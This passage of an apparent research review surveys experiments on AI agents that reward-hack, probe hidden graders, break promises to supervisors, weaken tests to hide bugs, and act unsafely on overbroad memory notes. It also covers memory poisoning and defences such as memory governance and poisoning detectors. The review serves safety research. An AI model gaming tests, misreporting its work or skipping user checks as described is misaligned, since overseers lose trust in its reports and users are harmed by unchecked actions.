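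The agent could see only its last four steps, which was enough to sustain a two-step loop. A cap on context length would have to be extremely tight to stop a hack this short. It is less clear how much of the behaviour was hacking, because the prompts didn't state the goal. When a weaker model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, was told to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear instructions don't explain most of the failure, but the 31-point gain suggests they explain a good part of it.

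*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate case. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests from the results. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. An agent like this uses feedback to investigate the grader, so the number of submissions matters as well as the feedback from each one.

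### False, random and missing scores

Kwon and colleagues give the main reason to doubt that restricting feedback helps, although most of these results suggest it should. They had Qwen-3.5-9B attempt programming tasks up to 50 times each and ScienceWorld tasks up to ten times, with as many as ten earlier attempts in the context. Some runs showed the true scores, while others showed random scores, no scores, or flipped scores, where a program that passed 90% of its tests was labelled 10%.

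The model did clearly better under every condition than with an empty context. Random and missing scores worked about as well as true ones. Flipped scores did slightly worse on the programming tasks, so the scores did affect the model's output, but the model did not get worse with each attempt, as a learner that relied on the scores should have.

A second experiment used six models and gave each one the same five past attempts under every condition, so that only the scores differed. True scores beat random scores, flipped scores and the empty context in just 14 of 360 task-model pairs. That is the often-quoted 4% of all pairs, but nearly 10% of the 147 pairs in which past attempts helped at all. The test is also strict, because a task counts as insensitive to reward if true and false scores both led to a perfect result.

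Kwon and colleagues then measured how strongly a model copies what it has seen. Let $M$ be a set of ten past attempts at a task $q$, and $\tau^*$ one of them. The effect of showing that attempt is

$$\Delta(\tau^*) = \log \pi_\theta(\tau^* \mid q, M) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau^* \mid q, M \setminus \{\tau^*\}),$$

averaged over the tokens of the attempt. It compares the model's probability of writing $\tau^*$ when the attempt is in the context with the probability when the other nine are there without it. For the lowest-scoring attempt, $\Delta$ was 0.416 without any scores, which makes each token about 1.5 times as likely on average. Attaching a score changed $\Delta$ by at most 0.058, or a factor of about 1.06 per token, and it took a false label that presented the worst attempt as the best to get that much. The effect of the reward was thus about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt.

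The same pattern appeared in the programs the model wrote. The researchers sampled 500 under each condition and counted how many had the same structure as one of the ten stored attempts.

| What the model saw besides the task | Programs matching a stored attempt |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.3% |
| Ten attempts without scores | 34.3% |
| Ten attempts with true scores | 30.5% |
| Ten attempts, all scored zero | About 27% |
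| Ten attempts and an instruction not to repeat them | About 30% |
| Attempts at a different task | About 13% |
| Written summaries of the attempts | About 12% |

Replacing the past attempts with summaries greatly reduced copying, while scoring every attempt zero or giving an explicit instruction against copying had little effect. An attempt's position mattered more than its score. When the best attempt was moved to the end of the list, the model reproduced it in 13.2% of samples, up from 3.0%. In a working session, a hack that has just succeeded would be the most recent and best-scoring attempt.

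These results cover only raw records, with no reflections or extracted lessons. The copying measurements come from a single model with 9 billion parameters, and no experiment tested a model with more than 100 billion. Kwon and colleagues say that other prompts, or models trained to learn from rewards in context, might produce a stronger response.

### Why the results conflict

Song and colleagues found that scores matter in ScienceWorld, while Kwon and colleagues found that they hardly matter. The two groups set up the same simulation differently. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, while Kwon and colleagues used Qwen-3.5-9B and stopped after ten attempts at each task. Song and colleagues set every score to zero, which also marks every attempt as a failure, whereas Kwon and colleagues deleted the scores, which leaves the attempts unrated. In these comparisons, Song and colleagues plotted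 the best result so far, and Kwon and colleagues plotted the average result at each attempt. Any of these differences could explain part of the disagreement.

A more general explanation is that scores matter most when the model has no other way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Qwen2.5-7B was right about only 6% of the bank queries at first, so its unmarked guesses were nearly useless as examples. The model that reconstructed unseen abstracts and the network that played slot machines in 2016 had only the score to guide them. A programming model, by contrast, can often judge a program by reading it, and it can work from a past attempt regardless of the label.

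If this is right, withholding scores should protect against some hacks much better than others. For example, when a judge model gives higher scores to answers that mention a certain textbook, an agent is unlikely to discover this without seeing its scores. But an agent that edits a test file and then runs the test can see that the edit worked, so hiding the official score afterwards changes very little. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of hack directly.

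### What a deployer should withhold

The copying results suggest that hiding the scores while leaving old attempts in the context may do little, and that removing the attempts would do more. The harm results support the first point, because the models in the checklist task could have inferred their failure from the request to reflect, and the models in *COBALT* went wrong because of a test result in plain text.

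Removing the attempts is less certain to help, because a model can reuse a hack without copying it word for word. Kwon and colleagues counted a program only if its structure matched an earlier attempt at the same task, so their measure would not detect an agent that learns to edit the tests on one task and does the same on the next. The Wordle models also reused their hack on puzzles with different answers. Summaries can preserve a hack too. In one transcript from McKee-Reid and colleagues, a model that had been fine-tuned on easier gameable tasks first reported honestly that the checklist was incomplete. It then wrote a reflection containing a deceptive plan, which it followed on the next attempt. Replacing the full transcript with that reflection would have removed the honest attempt and kept the plan. Notes that agents store between sessions can increase cheating in a similar way.

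Deployers can also make feedback coarser or rarer instead of removing it. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and a score on a ten-point scale carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. Ten scored submissions can therefore reveal up to 33 bits about a hidden grader, while ten verdicts can reveal up to 10. Coarser or rarer feedback limits an agent that must work out an unknown flaw step by step, as in the task with unseen abstracts. It gives much less protection against an agent that already suspects a particular flaw, since one bit is enough to confirm it.

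The strongest direct evidence for restriction still comes from Zhong and colleagues, who found that hiding the tests brought successful cheating on impossible tasks close to zero. Hiding the tests removed both a source of feedback and the thing the agents would have tampered with, so it's hard to say how much of the drop came from withholding feedback. Withholding feedback also lowers working agents' performance, which will often decide whether it is practical for a deployer. On current evidence, the case for hiding scores is good where the grader is separate from the agent's workspace and its flaws are hard to guess, but weak where the agent can check the result itself.

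### Reward-seeking learned in training

An agent may not need to see any score if training has already taught it what graders tend to reward. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is difficult to observe when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a model that aims to please the grader then behaves exactly like one that aims to do what the developer intended.

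Their solution was to give two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned each copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one set of documents, the grader prefers a harmless feature of style, such as double quotation marks in code, and the company's leadership prefers single ones. In the other set the preferences are reversed. Writing $G$ for the grader, $D$ for the developer, $f$ for the feature and $\neg f$ for its opposite, the measure is

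$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is how often the model's code shows the feature under each set of beliefs. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers put the beliefs into the weights because a model that reads such a claim in its prompt may recognise it as a test.

They applied this to four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, though the increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and company leadership, changed comparatively little, so greater responsiveness to documents about anyone's preferences doesn't fully explain the growth.

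The same method also changed how honestly models behaved. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use an editing tool it needs to finish the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Models trained to reward-hack showed a similar change. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained this way had an average gap of 86 points on one style feature, compared with 33 for the original model.

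Models like these may also look for feedback that the deployer has withheld. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints searched for the grader or read its code in up to a third of runs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, gives an example in which a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

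The checkpoints were never deployed in this form, so these rates don't apply to released models. But the results do show a kind of learning that context limits can't undo. In the promise test, the beliefs about the grader were in the weights, and the prompts contained nothing about its preferences. Further training can change such beliefs, but Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing a reward-seeking model for bad behaviour may only teach it more precisely what the grader rewards.

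## Experiments on memory kept between sessions, and on auditing it

A deployer can delete a stored note that describes a hack much more easily than it can remove a belief trained into a model's weights. But notes from honest work can also lead to cheating. Liang and colleagues found similar harm well outside coding.

### How a harmless session can do harm later

Liang and colleagues call this problem the memory trap. In each experiment, an agent first completed a short scripted session in which nobody requested or rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then opened a fresh session with a different task. They gave the agent either nothing from the first session, its full transcript, or a note the same model had written with a memory tool. The right way to do the second task was the same in every case, so any extra harm came from the memory.

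Suppose a user tells an agent to delete a scratch file without asking first. The agent could write this down too broadly, as a rule never to ask for confirmation. Or it could write an accurate note and later apply it to something much more serious. To separate these two errors, Liang and colleagues compare sets of situations. Let $H$ be the history of the first session and $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ the situations in which its lesson is justified. Let $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ be the situations that the stored memory $m$ covers as written, and $\mathrm{sc}_\pi(m)$ those in which the agent $\pi$ acts on it. The agent has written the memory too broadly if

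$$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \varnothing.$$

Suppose the agent acts on the memory without justification in a situation $x$, so that $x \in \mathrm{sc}_\pi(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H)$. If $x \in \mathrm{sc}(m)$, the agent is following a memory that is worded too broadly. If $x \notin \mathrm{sc}(m)$, the agent has applied the memory beyond its wording.

A transcript is the history itself, so its written scope is always correct, and it can cause harm only through how the agent applies it. A note can also cause harm by stating the wrong scope. In the simplest case, the agent follows notes to the letter, and skipping the check is safe only for scratch files. The agent then does no harm if the note keeps that condition, but if the note omits it and 90% of later tasks involve something other than scratch files, the agent wrongly skips the check in all of those tasks.

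### One-off permissions that became standing rules

The first experiments began with 20 coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused access token. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother, and the agent finished the job and wrote a note. The later tasks were simulated, and a model that rated the stakes out of ten gave them a median of 9, compared with 2 for the chores. In 200 of the later tasks, half in coding and half in everyday life, the agent could discover a reason to ask the user before acting. In another 100, no user was available, but an optional check would reveal the problem.

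Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in under 1% of episodes without memory. When they had their own notes, the rates were 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the type of task. One task was to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Sonnet 4.6 applied it without checking it in all ten runs when it had a note from a session in which it had deleted some benchmark results, compared with none of ten runs without memory.

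The notes all came from routine coding tasks, but they increased unsafe actions about as much in everyday tasks as in coding. In one everyday task, the agent cancelled a patient's home care visit without mentioning that her son, who would be there instead, had no training in giving her eye drops.

The user's wishes don't fully explain what the agents did. Someone who says "you don't need to keep asking me" may mean it generally, and the set-up encouraged general notes by asking the agent to write something about the user that would help in future sessions. But in some tasks no user was available, so running a check would have interrupted nobody, and the agents often skipped it anyway. The instructions for the later tasks also told them to be careful with risky or irreversible actions.

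A much weaker request, for speed on just one chore, had a similar effect. The resulting notes raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions to 51–72%. Only 32 of 575 such notes tied the request to that chore.

Stored reactions from users can also change how an agent judges their work. In another experiment, users described a painful event, such as failing an exam, and asked for kindness. Notes from these conversations made Sonnet 4.6 choose the user's poem over a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. It also missed 29% of the errors in the user's mathematics, up from 22%. Other users complained that careless praise had left their mistakes uncorrected. Notes from those conversations instead made Opus 4.7 claim to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from 1%.

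### Honest repairs that led to cheating

The cheating experiments started with ten sessions of legitimate maintenance. In each, somebody had changed a small program on purpose, but its test still checked for the old behaviour. The agent couldn't edit the program, and updating the test was the right fix. The agents often recorded this fix as a procedure for any test that didn't match the program.

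Liang and colleagues then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where the test was correct and the program was a safeguard with a bug, such as an access check that gave unknown roles administrator rights. The agent still couldn't edit the program, so it should have left the test failing and reported the bug. The researchers measured how often the agent changed the test so that it no longer caught the bug. The table gives these rates beside the rates of unsafe action in the everyday tasks where the agent should have asked the user.

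| Model | Unsafe actions: no memory | Transcript | Note | Bugs hidden: no memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | <1% | 34% | 79% | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Opus 4.7 | <1% | 23% | 58% | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

About 79% of the weakened tests made the same call as before but now expected the wrong output. Such a test passes while the bug remains and will fail if someone later fixes the program. A reviewer who looks only for deleted tests or checks would miss this, because none of the Claude models had deleted either after ten repair sessions.

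Both Sonnet models hid more than half of the bugs after a single repair session. Opus 4.8 hid 7% after one session, 8% after five, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. Each of these figures is based on only six notes, so a few unusually harmful ones could account for the jump to 41%.

On ImpossibleBench, such notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The rate rose by 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6. For Fable 5, the strongest of the five models, it rose from 18% to 19%.

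Fable 5 may be less resistant than this suggests. The rates count every run that reached the 300-message limit as honest, and memory changed how often runs reached it. Among finished runs, cheating rose from 22% to 34% for Fable 5 and from 60% to 95% for Opus 4.8. But leaving out the unfinished runs probably leaves out many honest ones, because an honest agent can't pass an impossible test and may keep trying until it runs out of messages.

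One transcript shows how a note and a failed attempt can together lead to cheating. Opus 4.8 first disregarded its note because the task involved different software. After its submission failed, it decided that the task matched the note exactly and edited the test. A deployer might have prevented the cheating by withholding the result of that submission, without changing the memory.

Liang and colleagues designed all these tasks to expose the problem, so the rates don't show how often it occurs in deployed systems. The first sessions were short and scripted, and the software loaded one memory automatically, whereas a working agent usually searches through many. Five of the six models came from Anthropic.

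### Why notes usually did more harm than transcripts

In the table, notes did more harm than transcripts in every comparison except Opus 4.8's unsafe actions, where the two were about equal. The gap was widest for Sonnet 5, which hid 82% of the bugs when it had notes and 1% when it had transcripts of the same ten sessions.

The most likely reason is that notes leave out conditions. A transcript of the repairs includes the evidence that somebody had changed the program on purpose. A note can reduce this to an instruction to fix the test, which then seems to apply to correct tests too. In the permission experiments, the user waived confirmation during a single chore, but 69–94% of the notes from each Claude model stated this as a standing rule.

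Overbroad wording can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 stated a standing rule in only 15% of its permission notes, but the notes still increased its unsafe actions. Its repair notes raised the share of hidden bugs from 36% to 96%. Notes are also shorter than transcripts and often phrased as advice, which may make them easier to follow, but the experiments didn't test this separately.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also acted unsafely with transcripts, in 10–60% of episodes. In 47 of the tasks, the agent had to apply a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful. Sonnet 4.6 went ahead about 83% of the time with either kind of memory. Liang and colleagues can't yet explain why transcripts had such a strong effect on these tasks.

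The transcripts in these experiments also contained only honest work, unlike the Wordle histories of Roth and colleagues, in which models kept reusing their own hack. Keeping transcripts instead of notes therefore makes most sense when the deployer has checked that the earlier sessions were honest.

### Copying an attempt or following a rule

These results are compatible with Kwon and colleagues' finding that replacing past attempts with summaries greatly reduced copying, because the two experiments measured different things. Kwon and colleagues counted programs that matched an earlier attempt at the same task, and a summary contains no program to copy. Liang and colleagues instead measured whether an agent applied a lesson from one task to another. A summary can preserve such a lesson while losing the conditions under which it holds.

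Other experiments fit this distinction. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small coding models tend to make minor edits when shown their own failed program. Adding a written reflection made successive attempts less similar than feedback alone did, by 0.04–0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reflection also gave the best results of the three methods that showed the model its own output.

Notes can still keep an agent on an old approach. In one case from *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), an agent forecasting energy use received 21 notes, some of which closely matched the task. It had a working model after 9.2 minutes, compared with 21.4 minutes when it received the same number of notes from other tasks. But it stayed with the type of model the notes recommended, and its final error (0.588) was higher than with the notes from other tasks (0.543) or with no memory (0.538).

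A larger study seems harder to reconcile with the memory trap. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) damaged agents' stored experience to test whether the agents were using it. Replacing past transcripts with irrelevant ones sharply reduced success on most tasks. Corrupting summaries, or replacing them with meaningless symbols, usually changed little, even when an agent had only summaries to work with. Removing the summaries altogether did reduce success.

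Agents pay little attention to summaries, yet a short note raised unsafe actions from under 1% to about 80%. The difference in content probably explains part of this. Zhao and colleagues found that many summaries were too vague to guide a decision, whereas a rule against asking for confirmation is specific and easy to follow. A note about permission also only has to make an agent skip a step, while a summary about strategy has to help it do something difficult. Notes may therefore make an agent less safe even when they don't improve its performance.

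### Risk as memory accumulates

Liang and colleagues gave their agents one short memory at a time, but a working agent can build up thousands over several months. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens as that store grows. One test used 1,867 emails from a mailbox at the energy company Enron, dating from the period before its collapse. Violations accumulated for an agent with memory and for one without, partly because the emails became more sensitive, so simply counting failures over time would be misleading.

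They therefore kept the test questions fixed and changed only the memory. They replayed the first $\ell$ interactions to build up a memory, asked 40 questions without letting the agent store anything new, and repeated this every 200 interactions. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and if the researchers could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. If $U_a(x,\ell)$ is 1 for such a violation and 0 otherwise, the rate for memory design $a$ over the question set $\mathcal{T}$ is

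$$q_a(\ell) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{T}} U_a(x,\ell).$$

Two of the tests simulated an office assistant, one at a medical practice and one at a university registrar, with about 4,000 interactions each. The violations included revealing private details to the wrong person and making unauthorised commitments. The violation rate rose to about 30–50% with memory designs that searched widely through old material, but stayed flat, often at 10–20%, with a design that favoured recent exchanges. The upward trend mostly remained when the researchers shuffled the interactions, so the amount of stored content mattered more than its order.

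These rates overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the stress test used questions on which at least one memory design had already failed. Randomly chosen questions gave lower rates but the same upward trend.

Memory designs that often returned summaries tended to do worse than those that returned the original text. In one example, two emails authorised severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 for two employees. The software summarised them as a range for European staff, and the assistant then told a third employee to expect £20,000, which neither email had promised.

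A second experiment used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms on which agents can use a person's files and command line and keep their memory in plain text files. Each agent had its own note about a routine task that could lead it to expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers surrounded this note with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless developer notes and ran 20 tasks. Violations increased with the amount of memory in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw.

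The risky note was the same throughout, so an auditor who had tested it in an otherwise empty memory would have underestimated the danger. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the extra material drew attention away from safety instructions, and that routine talk of configurations made credentials seem ordinary. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations from each other, or from a general effect of longer contexts. The exact rates are also uncertain because there were only 20 tasks.

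A larger memory doesn't necessarily weaken the effect of a harmful note, either. When Liang and colleagues added about 1,200 characters about gardening and other interests to the memory file, rates of unsafe action changed by at most five points.

None of the violations that Al-Tawaha and colleagues counted was a reward hack, so it remains unknown how quickly reward hacking would increase as memory grows. Their method could measure this if the fixed questions were tasks that an agent can pass by cheating.

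### Where a deployer can check memory

A deployer can check a memory when the agent writes it, while it is in storage, when the software retrieves it, and when the agent acts on it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for the first three checks, called SSGM (Stability and Safety Governed Memory). It places software between the agent and its memory store, so the agent can't read or change the store directly.

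When the agent proposes an update $\Delta M$, the software compares it with a protected set of core facts $M_{\text{core}}$. It rejects the update if the two contradict each other, which Lam and colleagues write as

$$\Delta M \wedge M_{\text{core}} \models \bot.$$

This would block a note that contradicts a known company policy. It would probably let through a note that the user dislikes confirmation requests, unless someone had already added a rule about confirmation to the core facts.

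For storage, SSGM keeps the agent's working memory alongside a log of the original events that nobody can alter. It periodically corrects the memory against this log to stop errors from building up through repeated summarising, as when a liking for mildly spicy food gradually becomes a love of very spicy food. If each rewrite adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, the total after $T$ rewrites can reach $T\epsilon$. Correcting the memory every $N$ rewrites limits the total to about $N\epsilon$, plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. With 1,000 rewrites and a correction after every 20, the limit is roughly 50 times lower.

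That result depends on the corrections working, and it is most useful when each rewrite adds only a small error. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, agents often lost an important condition the first time they wrote a note. An auditor could still use the log to recover the condition. But Lam and colleagues propose to measure drift by comparing numerical representations of meaning, and a rule about deleting scratch files might look very similar on that measure to a rule about deleting any files.

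At retrieval, the software checks who may read a memory, where the memory came from and how fresh it is. One formula for freshness is

$$w(\Delta\tau) = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right),$$

where $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the software last successfully retrieved the memory, and $\eta$ and $\kappa$ control how quickly it fades. With $\eta = 30$ days, $\kappa = 1$ and a cutoff of 0.5, a memory expires after about 21 days without use. However, every successful retrieval restarts the clock, so a note about a profitable hack might never expire. A deployer worried about hacking could count from the day the agent wrote the note instead.

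SSGM has no separate check on the action itself. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that software outside the model authorise actions, and that old or out-of-context memories be verified before they influence important actions. Liang and colleagues similarly suggest asking the user before taking an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. A check of this kind could have stopped the payment to the unverified account, however the agent had worded its note. It would do less against cheating on tests, because editing a test file is an ordinary action that is easy to undo.

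Lam and colleagues present SSGM as a design and leave its main claims for others to test. They expect the checks to slow agents down and warn that a strict filter could reject genuine changes, such as a user's new address.

### Judging a memory by its effects

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested a monitor at the retrieval step. It uses a question and the memories retrieved for it to predict whether the answer will be unsafe. It caught 97% of violations in the medical scenario and 98% in the university one, but the reported scores imply that only about half of its medical alarms and two fifths of its university alarms were correct. The software can respond to an alarm by leaving out the suspect memories or answering without any memories, so false alarms would deprive the agent of some useful ones.

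An attacker may also plant false records or instructions in an agent's memory to influence later sessions, which is known as memory poisoning. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for such memories by predicting what they will make the agent do. To show why this is needed, the paper describes a flight-booking agent with a harmless memory that looks suspicious and another that looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address.

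DriftGuard learns from paired replays of the same task. The researchers stop an agent just before an action and rewrite one retrieved memory to remove whatever seems harmful. They then let the agent finish the task once with the original memory and once with the new version, and record four yes-or-no results:

- whether the agent's next action changed;
- whether a successful attack disappeared;
- whether a policy violation disappeared;
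- whether a task that had failed now succeeded.

They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result. This would be too slow during live use, because every retrieved memory needs its own replay. They therefore train a model with about 7 billion parameters to predict the four results from what is known before the action. The risk score is the highest of its four predicted probabilities:

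$$s = \max(\hat{y}_{\text{action}}, \hat{y}_{\text{attack}}, \hat{y}_{\text{violation}}, \hat{y}_{\text{task}}).$$

If $s$ reaches a set threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent sees it.

On three benchmarks of planted memories, DriftGuard detected more of the harmful ones than Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 did when asked to rank the memories by risk. On the hardest benchmark, where about 4% of the memories were harmful, DriftGuard found 55% of the harmful ones at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones, compared with 40% for the best of the other models. Out of 1,000 memories, it would find 23 of the 41 harmful ones, miss 18 and raise 96 false alarms.

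DriftGuard did better as a live defence, in tests with three kinds of attack on three sets of tasks. The attacks succeeded 20–77% of the time with no defence, 9–20% when a language model audited the memories, and 3–6% with DriftGuard. DriftGuard added 1.5 seconds per task, compared with 8.5 seconds for the language-model auditor.

The low thresholds probably help explain this success. DriftGuard rewrote any memory with a score above 0.03–0.09, depending on the tasks. Since it rewrites memories instead of deleting them, a false alarm needn't remove anything useful. But task success collapsed when the researchers set the threshold near zero and rewrote almost everything.

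DriftGuard was also clearly less accurate when it wasn't given the agent's earlier actions in the task. This fits the results of Liang and colleagues, in which a rule suitable for a scratch file was dangerous for a payment.

The tests didn't include notes from honest work like those in the memory trap. DriftGuard might detect some of these, since it looks for memories that change an agent's actions, but repairing them would be harder. It can remove a planted payment address, but to repair a rule against asking for confirmation, it would have to restore a condition the note no longer contains. Pan, Chen and colleagues also changed only one memory at a time during training, so the system may miss harm that arises from several memories together. They warn that rewriting memories may not be safe against attacks the system hasn't encountered.

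### What reading the notes can reveal

Reading stored notes still helps. The language-model auditor in the DriftGuard tests reduced successful attacks considerably, and a note that openly describes a hack should be at least as easy to spot as a planted instruction. An auditor with a record of the original session can also find conditions that a note has left out. Liang and colleagues had a model compare 599 notes with the instructions behind them, rating how much permission each gave on a scale from 0 (one action, once) to 4 (general permission, including for irreversible actions that affect others). It rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. Two other models agreed with it to within one level on at least 94% of the notes.

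But the narrower notes were not much safer. Notes rated 2 or lower led to unsafe actions in 79% of episodes, compared with 86% for notes rated 4. Both figures are close to the average for Sonnet 4.6, the most affected model. A deployer who rejected every note broader than its instruction would lose almost all of the agent's memory and its benefits, and some of the remaining notes could still be dangerous. There may have been too few narrow notes to show a clear pattern, since three quarters of all notes had broadened by at least two levels.

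An audit that misses harmless-looking notes gives much less protection than its record on obvious ones suggests. In the earlier example with 100 attempts, an auditor who caught nine notes out of ten cut the expected uses of a hack from about 57 to 12. An auditor who caught only 55% would cut them to about 35.

A deployer can also test a note's effect by running the agent on a fixed set of tasks with and without it. Ten tasks are enough to detect a large effect. If a note makes the agent act unsafely 80% of the time, the chance that it acts safely on all ten is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. Small effects need more tasks. At a 5% rate, similar to Fable 5's in the table, the agent would act safely on all ten tasks 60% of the time, and the deployer would need 59 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe action.

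These calculations assume that the tests include the kinds of task in which the note does harm. This is hard to ensure, since few auditors would think to use a request to cancel a care visit to test a note about deleting files. The OpenClaw results also suggest repeating the tests as the memory grows, because the same note can become more dangerous.

Another advantage of testing behaviour is that it works for memory nobody can read. Lam and colleagues list one system whose memory is a cache of the model's internal calculations instead of text. An auditor who can switch such a memory on and off can still compare how the agent behaves with and without it.

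Deployers could also try to prevent bad notes instead of catching them later. Liang and colleagues suggest training models to record the task, the occasion and the person who gave permission, so that a one-time request doesn't become a standing rule. Models could also learn to treat remembered preferences as evidence, not instructions, when the stakes are high. Neither remedy has test results yet. Better-worded notes alone are unlikely to be enough, since agents also acted unsafely on notes that were already narrow and on complete transcripts.

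## Measurements of behaviour as the context gets longer

A cap on context length limits everything an agent reads, so nobody has to judge which notes or transcripts are harmful. But it doesn't distinguish between two ways a long context can change behaviour. First, a model may follow an instruction less reliably when a lot of text, even irrelevant text, comes between the instruction and the model's next action. Researchers can test this effect of length by adding irrelevant text. Second, a longer context holds more past actions and results for the model to learn from. Researchers can test this effect by keeping the length roughly constant and changing what happened earlier.

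### Adding irrelevant text

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested the effect of context length almost in isolation. They took harmful and harmless agent tasks with simulated tools from the AgentHarm benchmark and added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the request. The padding was random tokens, fiction, factual articles related to the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks. The table shows how often four 2025 models refused harmful tasks when random tokens followed the request.

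| Model | Advertised window | Refusals without padding | Refusals with long padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | about 5% | about 40% at 200,000 tokens |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | about 80% | 10–40% at 200,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | roughly 10–20% | higher near the end of its window |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | very high | still very high at 150,000 |

The range for Grok 4 Fast comes from an inconsistency in the paper, which gives about 10% in its summary and half the original rate in its results.

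Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but this didn't make it more dangerous in this test because at 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but this is weak evidence of greater caution. It also completed fewer harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some refusals. Its refusal rate was lower at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000.

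In long contexts, a larger share of refusals came after the agent had already made a few tool calls, such as a search. This was especially true of Grok 4 Fast. It is a more worrying change, because an agent that refuses late may already have done part of the harm.

The position of the padding also mattered. The ability of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast to carry out tasks declined more slowly when the padding came before the request, which kept the request close to where the model began the task. If distance from an instruction is part of the problem, repeating the instruction might help as much as shortening the context.

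### Rules that fade during a session

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tests an agent as it debugs a web application. On its second turn, the agent reads a policy file containing eight formatting rules. Three are commission constraints, which require something in every reply, such as an incident number. The other five are omission constraints, which forbid something, such as bullet points or the word "however". At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asks for a detailed incident report, and software checks it against every rule.

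The study covered 12 models and 4,416 trials. In some runs, the agent also had descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools in its context, which added about 10,000 tokens. Results for individual rules are available for four models. The table shows the percentage of reports that obeyed the ban on bullet points.

| Model | Extra tools | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
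| Mistral Large 3 | No | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Yes | 50 | 53 | 37 | 43 | 33 | 20 |
| Qwen 3.5 | No | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Yes | 10 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Nemotron 120B | No | 77 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
| Nemotron 120B | Yes | 43 | 37 | 40 | 23 | 33 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | No | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 97 |

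Mistral Large 3 included the incident number in every report, even as it broke the ban on bullet points more and more often. Gamage warns that a deployer who monitors only the required items would miss this kind of failure. Many security rules, such as never revealing a password, are prohibitions like the ban on bullet points.

The title overstates the results. Mistral also used more code blocks as the session went on, but in all four models the other three prohibitions held in at least 87% of reports at every depth. One requirement also failed often, with Qwen 3.5 adding a compulsory closing tag to fewer than half of its reports at every depth. The experiment didn't include any real security rules, which models may follow more reliably than a ban on bullet points.

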